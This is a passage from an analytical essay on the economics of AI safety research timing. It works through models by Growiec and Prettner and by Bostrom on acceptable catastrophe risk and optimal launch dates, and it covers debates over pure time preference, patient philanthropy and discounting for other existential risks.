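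However, these limits also depend on where utility reaches zero. Growiec and Prettner start from today's consumption, which their results imply is about 47,000 times subsistence. That would fit consumption measured in dollars a year with subsistence set at one dollar. At $\gamma=1.5$, people would already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility, so growth could add almost nothing to it. The table repeats the calculation for people at 20 times subsistence.

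| Curvature | Acceptable risk at 47,000 times subsistence | At 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=1$ | 45% | 72% |
| $\gamma=1.5$ | 0.28% | 14% |
| $\gamma=2$ | 0.001% | 2.7% |

Steeper utility still makes the planner much more cautious, but at $\gamma=1.5$ the acceptable risk is 50 times as high as in the published result. Twenty may not be the right number either. Anyone arguing for a limit as strict as 0.28 percent needs to justify the subsistence level more carefully than the growth rate.

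Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay to remove the risk, a question Jones took up in 2025. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30 percent a year, this is like setting consumption back by seven years. The result is less sensitive to the subsistence level. At 20 times subsistence, the planner would still pay 73 percent. For a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone immediately and a further 1 percent chance that it does so after 50 years, the published figure is 25 percent.

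From these figures, Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on safety. That is probably right, but the best research budget depends on how much the next dollar reduces the risk, not just on how much people would pay to eliminate it. If spending had no effect on the risk, the planner should spend nothing, however much eliminating it would be worth.

They also warn that one number, $\gamma$, describes both how people spread consumption over time and how willing they are to gamble with extinction. People may accept risks to their own lives that they would not want humanity to take. In practice, a few leaders who are unusually tolerant of risk may make the decision.

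### Counting only people alive now

Longer lives can justify far more risk than extra consumption can. With $\gamma=2$ and consumption at 20 times subsistence, unlimited wealth would raise yearly utility from 0.95 to 1, which justifies at most a 5 percent risk of immediate death. Doubling someone's remaining lifespan at the same standard of living justifies up to a 50 percent risk of immediate death if each year counts equally. Jones found that the acceptable risk in his model was much higher when AI also reduced mortality.

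Bostrom builds his model around this gain. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, and assumes that safe superintelligence would cure ageing. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and $m_1$ the rate after a safe launch, with $q_0$ and $q_1$ for the quality of life before and after. With constant death rates, life expectancy is 1 divided by the rate. If launching carries a risk $a$ of killing everyone, then launching now is better than never launching when

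$$(1-a)\frac{q_1}{m_1}>\frac{q_0}{m_0},\qquad\text{or}\qquad a<1-\frac{q_0m_1}{q_1m_0}.$$

Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years today and 1,400 years after a safe launch. The second figure assumes that people would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If quality of life stays the same, the acceptable risk is 97 percent. If safe superintelligence adds only 20 years, the acceptable risk is 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also becomes twice as good.

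Growiec and Prettner discuss whether AI could lower other risks, but only other threats to humanity's survival, which they consider much smaller than the threat from AI. Their planner doesn't count ordinary deaths as a loss because humanity continues. For someone alive today, however, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years would justify a risk of about 44 percent, even with 3 percent time preference and no improvement in the quality of life.

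### Waiting for safer AI

Bostrom's more useful result is about how long to wait. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at $a_0$ and safety progress reduces it at a continuous rate $k$. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Expected remaining life is longest if the launch happens at

$$t^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{a_0(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. The risk at that moment is

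$$a^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k},$$

which doesn't depend on the initial risk. A more dangerous starting point means a longer wait for the same final level of safety.

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's planner waits 9.4 years and launches at a risk of 19 percent. If it falls by 50 percent a year, the planner waits 3.9 years and launches at 3.4 percent. Expected remaining life is about 700 years with an immediate launch, 910 years at the slower rate of safety progress and 1,230 at the faster rate. Faster safety progress therefore benefits people alive today by making the launch both earlier and safer.

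Bostrom also considers people for whom extra years lose value as life gets longer. He applies curvature to years of life, whereas Growiec and Prettner apply it to consumption. His main curvature value is 0.26, taken from studies of how people value lifespan. At that value, a life twice as long is worth 1.67 times as much, so someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. In the simple choice between 40 and 1,400 years, these preferences lower the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 93 percent.

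The effect of curvature on waiting is also modest. Bostrom's example assumes a time preference of 3 percent, a life twice as good after launch, and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Curvature then raises the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the initial risk is 50 percent, and from zero to 1.1 years if it is 20 percent.

The death rate is a larger problem. Bostrom's 2.5 percent a year gives the right remaining life expectancy but implies around 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the population. The same formula for $a^*$ holds when death rates change with age, as long as $m_0$ is the death rate at the time of launch. With 0.76 percent, the planner in the example above would wait 20 years instead of 9.4 and launch at a risk of 6 percent. The death rate of people alive now will rise as they age, so the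 best wait is between 9.4 and 20 years, probably closer to 20. The 97 percent limit doesn't change, because it depends on remaining life expectancy.

### Priority to the worse off

The best time to launch differs widely between people, which an average does not show. If the risk from launching was falling by 10 percent a year, someone with a 6 percent chance of dying this year would want to launch once that risk fell to 36 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a safe launch. If life would be no better after launch, she therefore gains from waiting as long as safety is improving and she stays young.

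Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many won't live long enough to see the odds improve. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

This depends on who counts as worse off. If having already lived a long time counts as good fortune, the young deserve more weight, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects this view with an example of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will each die at 30 without a drug, of which there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the younger patient has a stronger claim just for having lived less. He considers total lifespan a more plausible measure, which gives the two equal claims.

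Another view is that a person needs about 70 good years and gains little from more. That would favour a much later launch, since an early one could deprive the young of their full lives while offering the old little. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which safe superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

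In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that counting years of healthy life ignores other things people care about, such as their children's happiness and the world not ending. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view on its own. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He also argues that concern for children favours waiting while concern for parents favours haste, and that the two may roughly cancel.

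Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This objection is strong because, with a 97 percent limit, a 4 percent chance of living 1,400 years is enough to justify risking everyone's life. A third reader replied that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, so the view is close to what they want. But even modest concern for future generations lowers the acceptable risk. If their future is worth nine times as much as the long lives of everyone alive today, the planner in Bostrom's example launches only when the risk is at most about 2 percent, rather than 19 percent.

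### From a launch date to a research schedule

Bostrom's planner chooses when to launch, while safety progress continues at a fixed rate. A research planner instead controls the research but not the arrival date. Two parts of Bostrom's model still apply to her problem.

The first is the date weight. If only people alive today count, a success in year 20 helps fewer of them than one in year 5. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent, the later success counts 69 percent as much as the earlier one. In the earlier example with two arrival dates and logarithmic returns, this raises the best share to spend early from 60 to 77 percent. At the actual death rate of 0.76 percent, the share is 65 percent. If future generations are worth nine times as much as existing people, even the higher death rate raises the share to only 61 percent. The person-affecting view may therefore have little effect on the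 research schedule, even though it changes the best launch date a great deal.

The second is that research may be most productive once the dangerous system exists. Bostrom expects a burst of progress then, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, risk falls by 5 percent a year for the ten years before the system is ready, then by 70 percent a year for about four months, and then by 25 percent over the following year. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system is ready.

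If the planner could also speed up development, she would build the system immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. She would launch at a risk of about 26 percent, compared with 16 percent if she waited the full ten years first. A planner who maximizes the probability of a safe transition would never accept the higher risk to launch sooner.

The burst gives a funder who can't choose the date a reason to keep some money and trained researchers ready for when the system exists. They are useful only if developers pause, or at least give researchers access before launch. If developers do neither, the funder should treat the period before the system exists as the only chance to do the work.

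## Pure time preference

Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At a yearly rate $\rho$, a benefit $t$ years away gets $e^{-\rho t}$ times the weight of the same benefit today. At 3 percent, a year of life 20 years from now gets 55 percent of the weight of a year of life today, and a year of life a century from now gets 5 percent.

### What the rate leaves out

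Other yearly rates also make later things worth less today and are easy to confuse with $\rho$. The interest rate $r$ is what saved money earns. It makes a dollar today worth more than a dollar next year, even to someone who cares equally about both years. An extra dollar also means less to richer people, so if consumption grows at rate $g$ and the curvature of utility is $\gamma$, the value of an extra dollar falls by $\gamma g$ a year. Finally, nobody may be around to enjoy a later benefit. Bostrom models this risk directly as a death rate, so his discount rate covers only how much less people care about later years.

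In a simple growth model where people save as much as they want to, interest, time preference and growing wealth fit together as

$$r=\rho+\gamma g.$$

Economists call this the Ramsey formula. If $\rho$ is 2 percent, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and $\gamma$ is 1.5, the interest rate is 5 percent, and only 2 percentage points of that come from impatience.

If a modeller uses that 5 percent as the yearly rate of decline in the date weight, a safe arrival in 20 years counts for 37 percent as much as one today. More than half of the discount comes from people being richer by then, which is a good reason to give them fewer dollars but not to care less whether they survive.

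### The case against discounting welfare

Frank Ramsey, the British mathematician behind the formula, studied how much a nation should save. In 1928 he called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on a weak imagination, although he included a discount rate in some of his calculations.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1983 that a difference in timing has no moral importance in itself. He pointed out that at a discount rate of 5 percent, effects on people's welfare next year count more than a thousand times as much as effects in 200 years. Distance in time correlates with things that matter, such as uncertainty, but so roughly that Parfit wanted to drop the discount rate altogether. On this view, a planner who thinks late research is less likely to help should assign it a lower probability of success without discounting the value of success.

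Parfit considered six arguments for discounting. One is that many people care less about the further future, so perhaps their democratic government should too. He replied that this may settle what a government is entitled to do, but not whether the voters are right. In a later essay, Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted more dessert. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one pleasure in Cleopatra's time outweighs hundreds of millions of equal pleasures now.

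Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) argues that many of the people whose later welfare economists discount are alive today. Someone born 40 years after you lives each stage of life 40 years later, so a 2 percent rate gives her whole life 45 percent of the weight of yours. Anyone who thinks that people alive today count equally, whatever their age, can't accept this. The argument applies well to AI timing because most people who would live through an arrival in the 2030s have already been born.

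Some public policies also imply a rate close to zero. The economist Kenneth Arrow cited rules for nuclear waste, which require a very low chance of a leak within ten thousand years. Even a modest discount rate would give almost no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away, so the rules make sense only if policymakers hardly discount those deaths at all.

### The case for it

*Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes two main ways to choose a discount rate for public projects, one based on ethics and the other on market prices. William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate change, is a leading defender of using market evidence. He chooses $\rho$ and $\gamma$ together so that his model matches the returns people earn on investments. In the 2007 version, $\rho$ was 1.5 percent and $\gamma$ was 2, which gives a return of 5.5 percent if consumption grows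 by 2 percent a year. If ordinary investments pay that much, a climate project that pays 2 percent leaves future people poorer than they could have been. Nordhaus also thinks such a model should reflect the trade-offs people make, not the modeler's ethical views.

That argument is strong when the alternative to a project is to leave future people more money. It is much weaker for extinction, since a larger fund can't compensate people who are dead or never exist. Interest rates also mostly reflect how people trade their own consumption now against their own consumption later, which is poor evidence of how much they think other people's lives should count.

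Another defence is that equal treatment requires too much sacrifice from people living now. Suppose output is proportional to capital and investment earns 5 percent. With $\gamma=1.5$ and no time preference, the best plan is to save two-thirds of all income forever. A time preference rate of 2 percent lowers this to 40 percent. Arrow took the problem seriously and thought that morality leaves people some room to favour themselves. Parfit preferred to limit the sacrifice directly. A safety planner could do this by capping yearly research spending, much as Gan caps lost services, without treating later deaths as less important.

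In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen defends discounting on grounds of special concern. He accepts that moral philosophers broadly agree on a rate of zero, but suggests they have neglected reasons that depend on who is acting. Parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and people alive today may likewise owe more to their near descendants than to distant ones.

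Parfit had raised two objections to this idea. He argued that special concern might justify giving small benefits to one's own family first, but not discounting grave harms to others. He also argued that it can't support a constant discount rate, because people may care much more about their children than about their great-grandchildren, but hardly more about the twentieth generation than the twenty-first. Mogensen finds neither objection convincing.

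Even if Mogensen is right, special concern gives little reason to prefer a safe arrival in 2030 to one in 2045, since mostly the same people would be alive at both dates. It matters more for how much weight to give the far future, and therefore how much to spend in total.

### Who pays, and when

A higher rate of pure time preference can speed up safety research or reduce it, depending on where the money comes from. If a fund can buy only safety research, discounting can only move money between arrival dates, and it moves money towards the early ones. In the example with arrival in year 5 or year 20, a 3 percent rate raises the best early share from 60 to 80 percent. For the small funder spending year by year, with 5 percent interest, a 5 percent hazard rate for AI's arrival and $\eta=0.5$, the same 3 percent rate raises initial spending from 5 to 11 percent of the fund a year. Spending then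 falls by 6 percent a year instead of staying flat.

Now suppose a government pays for the research out of taxes, so that every dollar costs people some consumption in the year they pay it. The cost comes at once, but the benefit comes only when AI arrives. With a constant hazard rate $h$, discounting multiplies the expected benefit by

$$\int_0^\infty h e^{-hs}e^{-\rho s}\,ds=\frac{h}{h+\rho}.$$

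With a 5 percent hazard rate and 3 percent time preference, the hazard rate divided by the sum of the two rates is 0.05/0.08, or 62.5 percent. The best level of spending is proportional to this ratio raised to the power $1/(1-\eta)$, which is the ratio squared when $\eta=0.5$. Spending is therefore 61 percent lower than it would be with no time preference. It falls by the same proportion in every year because discounting shrinks the costs and benefits of later research equally. Time preference matters less if AI is likely to come sooner, because the benefit is less remote. With a hazard rate of 20 percent, the same 3 percent cuts spending by only 24 percent.

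These figures hold the value of success fixed, but discounting usually lowers that too. If a safe transition gives humanity a thousand more years of constant value, a 3 percent discount rate makes them worth 33 undiscounted years when AI arrives. Combined with discounting over the wait for AI, this reduces the value of a unit of research to about 2 percent of its undiscounted value. The fund's schedule doesn't change, because the value of success cancels out of it, but the government's budget falls almost to zero.

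Many donors decide both how much to give and when to spend it. When a donor sets aside part of her salary for AI safety, impatience makes her give less, because giving means giving up consumption. Once the money is in a fund that she won't use for anything else, impatience makes her spend it sooner. Knowing that she discounts at 3 percent is therefore not enough to predict whether she will fund more research this year.

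### Patient donors

A donor who doesn't discount can do more good by investing her money and giving later, because other people are impatient. With the numbers in the Ramsey formula above, her money grows by 5 percent a year, while the good that a dollar does by raising consumption falls by 3 percent a year as people get richer. Waiting therefore increases the good her money does by 2 percent a year, which is the rate at which other people discount. After 50 years, she can do 2.7 times as much good as today.

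In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concludes that, under standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their money in most circumstances. When there are other funders, a patient donor should often invest everything until he is rich enough to get the others to follow his preferred schedule by subsidising them.

In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) treats the problem as a game. In the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing later. An example with two funders shows why. Each has \$100 million and earns 5 percent a year, but one discounts at 5 percent a year and the other at 1 percent. Each takes the other's plan as given, and the good done each year rises with the logarithm of their total spending.

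On his own, the impatient funder would spend \$5 million a year forever. Knowing that someone else will pay later, he spends \$6 million a year and runs out after 36 years. By then the patient fund has grown to \$600 million and takes over, with spending that starts at \$6 million a year and rises by 4 percent annually. Trammell attributes this "first-mover advantage" to impatient funders, who can use up their own money and leave later spending to patient funders. If the patient fund starts with only \$10 million, its spending starts after 79 years.

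The prospect of transformative AI shortens the wait a great deal. Suppose AI arrives with a yearly hazard of 5 percent, and research helps only if AI arrives in the year the research is done. The impatient funder now starts at \$16 million a year and runs out of money after about 10 years, when the patient funder starts spending. AI has a 39 percent chance of arriving before then. If research stays useful for longer, there is even less reason to wait. Patience can still justify saving in case AI arrives late, but a plan to invest for a century makes little sense for someone with Ord's forecast.

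Patient philanthropy has also met more general objections. In the introduction to 80,000 Hours' interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*, the hosts worry that humanity might destroy itself before a trust spends its money, or that future people might be so rich that they don't need it. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* imagines giving \$10 billion to poor people who invest it at 7 percent and own \$8.68 trillion a century later. If recipients can invest as well as a foundation, giving them the money now leaves them with more choices. A patient donor could answer that most recipients would spend the money sooner, and that he also cares about people not yet born.

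How the cost of reducing risk changes over time is a harder question for safety research. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that nobody has a simple model or empirical estimate of this change for existential risk. If the cost rises by more than the interest rate, saved money will buy less risk reduction later than it would now, however patient the donor is.

### When to launch

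Bostrom's planner chooses a launch date instead of a research budget. The risk of catastrophe at launch, $a$, falls at a continuous rate $k$ while she waits. As before, $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a safe launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the quality of life. To each person alive at the time, a safe launch is worth

$$C=\frac{q_1}{m_1+\rho}.$$

Consider what happens if she waits slightly longer. Measured per year of delay, people gain $q_0$ from ordinary life and $kaC$ from the lower risk. They lose $(m_0+\rho)(1-a)C$, because some die before the launch and the rest get its benefits later. She should launch when the gains no longer exceed the loss:

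$$q_0+kaC=(m_0+\rho)(1-a)C.$$

Solving for the risk gives the launch rule

$$a^*=\frac{(m_0+\rho)-\dfrac{q_0}{q_1}(m_1+\rho)}{k+m_0+\rho}.$$

This matches the formulas in Bostrom's appendices. With equal quality, the numerator is just $m_0-m_1$, and setting $\rho$ to zero then gives the rule without discounting. (One line of his derivation with discounting has a minus sign where a plus belongs, but the final formula is right.)

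If life is no better after launch, $\rho$ appears only in the denominator, so a higher $\rho$ makes the planner wait for a lower risk. Discounting shrinks the long life she hopes to gain much more than the short one she could lose. At 3 percent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years discounts to 33 years and one of 40 years to 18, so the ratio between them falls from 35 to less than 2.

A better life after launch pulls the other way, since it starts at once and an impatient planner wants it soon. Differentiating the launch rule shows that a higher $\rho$ raises the acceptable risk, and so hastens the launch, when

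$$\frac{q_1}{q_0}>1+\frac{m_0-m_1}{k}.$$

With $k=0.1$, the threshold is about 1.24, so discounting hastens the launch if life afterwards is at least about 24 percent better. At the actual death rate of 0.76 percent, a 7 percent improvement is enough. The threshold doesn't depend on $\rho$.

The table gives Bostrom's waiting times in years at a 3 percent discount rate. The times in brackets assume that life is twice as good after launch. A zero means launching immediately.

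| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (0) | Never (0) | Never (never) | Never (never) |
| 0.1% | 0 (0) | 142 (0) | 612 (122) | 784 (294) |
| 1% | 0 (0) | 29 (0) | 76 (27) | 93 (44) |
| 10% | 2.6 (0) | 11.3 (6.7) | 15.8 (11.1) | 17.4 (12.8) |
| 50% | 2.6 (1.9) | 3.9 (3.2) | 4.6 (3.9) | 4.9 (4.2) |
| 90% | 1.3 (1.1) | 1.7 (1.5) | 1.9 (1.7) | 2.0 (1.8) |

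Discounting matters most when safety improves slowly. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, and life after launch is only as good as before, Bostrom's planner launches immediately without discounting but waits 29 years with it. If the risk halves every year instead, she waits 3.9 years either way. A better life after launch shortens the wait only up to a point. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, she waits 4.1 years if life becomes ten times as good, and no improvement reduces the wait below 3.6 years.

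Bostrom says that discounting hastens the launch when the gap in quality is large enough. The required gap depends on how fast safety improves. In his tables for a doubling of quality, with an initial risk of 80 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 12.2 to 10.1 years. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the same change lengthens the wait from 21.9 to 31.4 years, because quality would then have to rise by a factor of about 3.4 for discounting to hasten the launch.

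The discount rate can matter even more if medicine stops ageing before the launch, because so few people are then dying that impatience is almost the only reason to hurry. Suppose the death rate has already fallen to the level Bostrom expects after the launch, the launch would still make life twice as good, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Without discounting, the planner waits 47 years, until the risk is 0.3 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, she waits 14 years and accepts a risk of 11 percent.

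All of this assumes a constant discount rate, which people often don't have. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant rate would have to be around 50 percent a minute to explain this. A planner with preferences like these could decide each morning that tomorrow is the best day to launch, and so never launch. A declining rate based on special concern can cause a milder version of the same problem, because dates that once seemed equally distant no longer do as they approach.

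A planner who controls research but not the launch date should respond differently to the same 3 percent discount rate. Suppose she counts only people alive today and uses Bostrom's death rate. In the two-date example, discounting then lowers the weight on the late date from 69 to 44 percent of the weight on the early one. This raises the best share to spend early from 77 to 99 percent, because 44 percent is just above the 43 percent threshold below which she would spend everything early. The result is the same whether or not life gets better after AI arrives. She can't postpone the arrival to make it safer, so discounting only makes her care less about being ready for a late one.

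## Other catastrophes that could strike before AI arrives

A pandemic, a nuclear war or an unforeseen danger could end civilization before transformative AI arrives, and the safety research done by then would be wasted. A planner can account for this by giving less weight to scenarios in which AI arrives later. If the annual risk of catastrophe is constant, the weight falls just as it would under pure time preference at a constant rate.

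### From a hazard rate to a date weight

Let $\delta$ be the hazard rate of a catastrophe unrelated to AI, and $X(t)$ the chance that none has struck by date $t$. Over a short time $dt$, a share $\delta\,dt$ of that chance disappears:

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=-\delta X,\qquad\text{so}\qquad X(t)=e^{-\delta t}.$$

If the hazard rate changes over time, the exponent is minus the sum of all the hazards up to $t$.

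Economists first used this weight for individual lives. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, multiplied the utility of later consumption by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, writes the objective as

$$E\left[\int_0^D e^{-\rho t}\,u(c(t))\,\mathbf 1\{t\le\zeta\}\,dt\right],$$

where $\zeta$ is the unknown date of death and $D$ is the latest it could be. The term $\mathbf 1\{t\le\zeta\}$ is 1 while the person is alive and 0 afterwards, so its average value is the chance of being alive, $X(t)$. With a constant hazard, utility at date $t$ gets the weight $e^{-(\rho+\delta)t}$. Because the two rates simply add up, nobody could tell from this person's plans whether she was impatient or expected to die young. The model in *On Uncertain Lifetimes* has no time preference, so the survival probabilities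 do all the discounting. A safety planner who agrees with Ramsey and Parfit is in the same position.

In the scheduling problem, a safe arrival at $t$ requires that AI arrives then and that nothing else has struck first. If the two events are independent, the objective is

$$J=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,e^{-\delta t}\,Q(S(t))\,dt.$$

Here $p(t)$ has to describe when AI would arrive if no other catastrophe happened first. Cotton-Barratt instead uses the probability of facing the AI problem at all, which already accounts for the risk that another catastrophe happens first. Multiplying that kind of forecast by $e^{-\delta t}$ would count this risk twice.

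A hazard rate, unlike a pure time preference, can be factually wrong. Ord points out that with a pure time preference of 1 percent a year, a billion years of damage starting in 500 years counts for less than one year of the same damage today. A permanent hazard of 1 percent a year would give the same weights, but it would also mean that humanity has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years.

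### Is 2 percent a year too high?

Cook and Corlouer chose an annual discount rate of 2 percent, which makes a success in 2100 worth 21 percent as much as one in 2022. A commenter who was considering extinction risk from causes other than AI thought this rate was far too high. The success function already covers the risk from AI, so the weight given to the date of success should exclude it.

On that reading, the objection is right. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives Ord's estimates for the other dangers:

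| Danger | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics, all other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 each |

Together these come to about 8.7 percent a century, or 0.09 percent a year. Cook and Corlouer's hazard of 2 percent a year would mean an 86 percent chance of catastrophe within a century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes Ord's warning that his numbers only show the right order of magnitude, but even ten times his annual rate would be less than half of theirs.

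Cook and Corlouer's rate covers extinction, lesser disasters that would make the fund's work useless, and dangers nobody has identified. They add that it can also stand for the chance that someone else solves the problem first.

It may seem odd to treat a solution by someone else like a catastrophe, but the algebra supports it. Suppose an event with hazard rate $\kappa$ would make the fund's work irrelevant and leave a chance $q$ of a safe transition. If AI arrives at $t$, the overall chance of success is

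$$e^{-\kappa t}Q(S)+(1-e^{-\kappa t})\,q=q+e^{-\kappa t}\big(Q(S)-q\big).$$

The schedule affects only the term containing $Q(S)$, which has weight $e^{-\kappa t}$ whatever the value of $q$. For extinction, $q$ is 0; if someone else solves the problem, $q$ is 1; and for a war that sets the world back, it might be somewhere in between. The hazard rates of all these events add up to a single rate. The 21 percent therefore describes how much the fund's research could still matter in 2100, but a success then might be just as valuable as one today.

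If extinction accounts for 0.09 percent a year, lesser disasters and other people's solutions have to account for the remaining 1.9 percent, which is about a 25 percent chance over 15 years. That doesn't seem absurd, because laboratories and governments also pay for safety research, but Cook and Corlouer give no breakdown. They also think it unrealistic for a solution to come as a surprise, since a funder would normally see it coming and could change her plans.

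The table compares the rates in the example where AI arrives in year 5 or year 20, and for the small funder with 5 percent interest, a 5 percent hazard rate for AI's arrival and $\eta=0.5$. With no discounting, the best early share is 60 percent, and the small funder starts by spending 5 percent of the fund a year.

| Yearly rate | Weight 15 years later | Weight 78 years later | Best early share | Small funder's starting rate |
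|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (Ord, without AI) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 61% | 5.2% |
| 0.5% (Cook and Corlouer, low) | 0.93 | 0.68 | 63% | 6% |
| 2% (best guess) | 0.74 | 0.21 | 73% | 9% |
| 5% (high) | 0.47 | 0.02 | 95% | 15% |

Switching from 2 percent to Ord's figure almost removes the effect of other catastrophes on the schedule. Still, using 2 percent when the right rate is near zero would do the fund little harm.

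### What the catastrophe destroys

The single rate works only for events that make all of the fund's work irrelevant. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that most disasters wouldn't do that. A nuclear war might kill most people but leave survivors, who could one day build AI and might still have the old research. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* separates events that make all resources useless from events in which donors lose access to their own. FTX's bankruptcy was the second kind, because it eliminated much of the expected funding but left existing research intact.

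Losing only the money has a much larger effect on the schedule. Take the two-date example and suppose there is a chance $\pi$ that the saved money disappears before the late date. The planner would then face the late arrival with only the research she bought early, so she maximizes

$$(0.3+0.7\pi)\ln e+0.7(1-\pi)\ln(2-e).$$

If the chance of losing the money is 2 percent a year for 15 years, $\pi$ is 26 percent and the best early share is 96 percent. If the same hazard applies to the whole world, the best early share is 73 percent. The share is higher when only the money is lost because early research is then all the planner has left, whereas a catastrophe that ends civilization makes that research useless at the late date. If the event made the early research obsolete but spared the money, the best early share would fall to 45 percent. A planner who uses a single rate for every disaster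 could therefore shift her spending in the wrong direction.

Insurance is another difference between individual death and extinction. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* assumes that people can buy annuities, which pay out only while the buyer is alive, at fair prices. A buyer's savings then earn $r+\delta$ for as long as she lives, and the extra $\delta$ cancels the effect of her death rate on how fast her spending grows. A planner worried about extinction can't make such a deal, because the other party would collect only after extinction, when nobody would be left to spend the money.

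### Hazards that change over time

A person's death rate rises with age. In Milevsky's example, a 65-year-old has a yearly hazard of 0.8 percent, which doubles about every seven years. She has a 5 percent chance of reaching 100, but would have a 75 percent chance if her hazard stayed at 0.8 percent.

The risk of catastrophe could rise or fall over time. Ord would discount the future only by the combined risk from all sources, which he calls the catastrophe rate. *The discount rate is not zero* reports his view that this rate must vary. He expects it to fall once the time of perils is over, but according to the essay, it probably won't fall to zero.

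Only the risk of catastrophe between the possible arrival dates affects research timing. If the hazard is 4 percent a year for the next five years and zero after that, both arrival dates in the example lose 18 percent of their weight, and the best early share stays at 60 percent. If the same dangerous period starts in year 5, only the late date's weight falls, and the best early share rises to 69 percent. A planner who expects a crisis soon and calm afterwards therefore has less reason to do research early than her average hazard suggests.

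Uncertainty about the hazard also makes the weight fall more slowly. Suppose a planner thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3.9 percent a year, which averages 2 percent. She should average the two survival probabilities rather than the two rates. Over 15 years this gives a weight of 0.77, close to the 0.74 she would get if the hazard were known to be 2 percent. Over 78 years it gives 0.49 instead of 0.21, because nearly all the worlds that last that long have the lower hazard.

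The planner's effective discount rate falls over time, but this doesn't cause the inconsistency that a declining rate of time preference can. If the world survives for 15 years, she lowers her probability of the high hazard from 50 to 36 percent. She could have predicted that change when she made her plan.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* uses this kind of averaging to argue for a low rate. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year in his work on climate change, and another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this was at least ten times too high. For someone who finds both estimates equally credible, the effective rate is much closer to Ng's over thousands of years, but over 15 years it is about 0.055 percent, halfway between the two. In the example with two arrival dates, the best early share is between 60 and 61 percent under either economist's estimate.

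### Hazards that money can reduce

Safety spending might make a pandemic less likely, though it can't change how patient a planner is. If a fund could pay for biosecurity as well as AI safety research, its date weight would therefore depend partly on its own spending.

Cook and Corlouer's medium case gives a rough idea of what this is worth. Their objective is 0.317, and an extra \$400 million raises it by 0.015. If the whole 2 percent were a danger to the world, halving it for one year would raise the chance of surviving that year by one percentage point. That adds 0.003 to the objective, which is as good as giving the fund about \$85 million. With Ord's 0.09 percent, halving the hazard for a year is worth only about \$4 million. (A lower rate would also raise the 0.317, but not by enough to close the gap.)

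There are two good reasons to estimate the components of the rate separately. First, one component is the chance that other people solve the problem, and it would make no sense for the planner to pay to reduce it. She would want that chance to be higher, even though this lowers the weight on her own late research. Second, reducing a real danger makes late arrivals of AI more likely to matter, which makes saving money more worthwhile.

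### When safe AI would end the danger

If safe AI could prevent other catastrophes, a planner who controls the launch date has to weigh the danger of launching too early against the danger of waiting. Suppose she only wants to maximize the chance that humanity gets through both. She considers launching at date $t$, when the risk that the system causes a catastrophe is $a(t)$. The chance of success is

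$$J(t)=e^{-\delta t}\,\big(1-a(t)\big).$$

If safety progress lowers $a$ at a continuous rate $k$, waiting slightly longer gains $ka$ per year and loses $\delta(1-a)$. She should launch when the two are equal, which happens at a risk of

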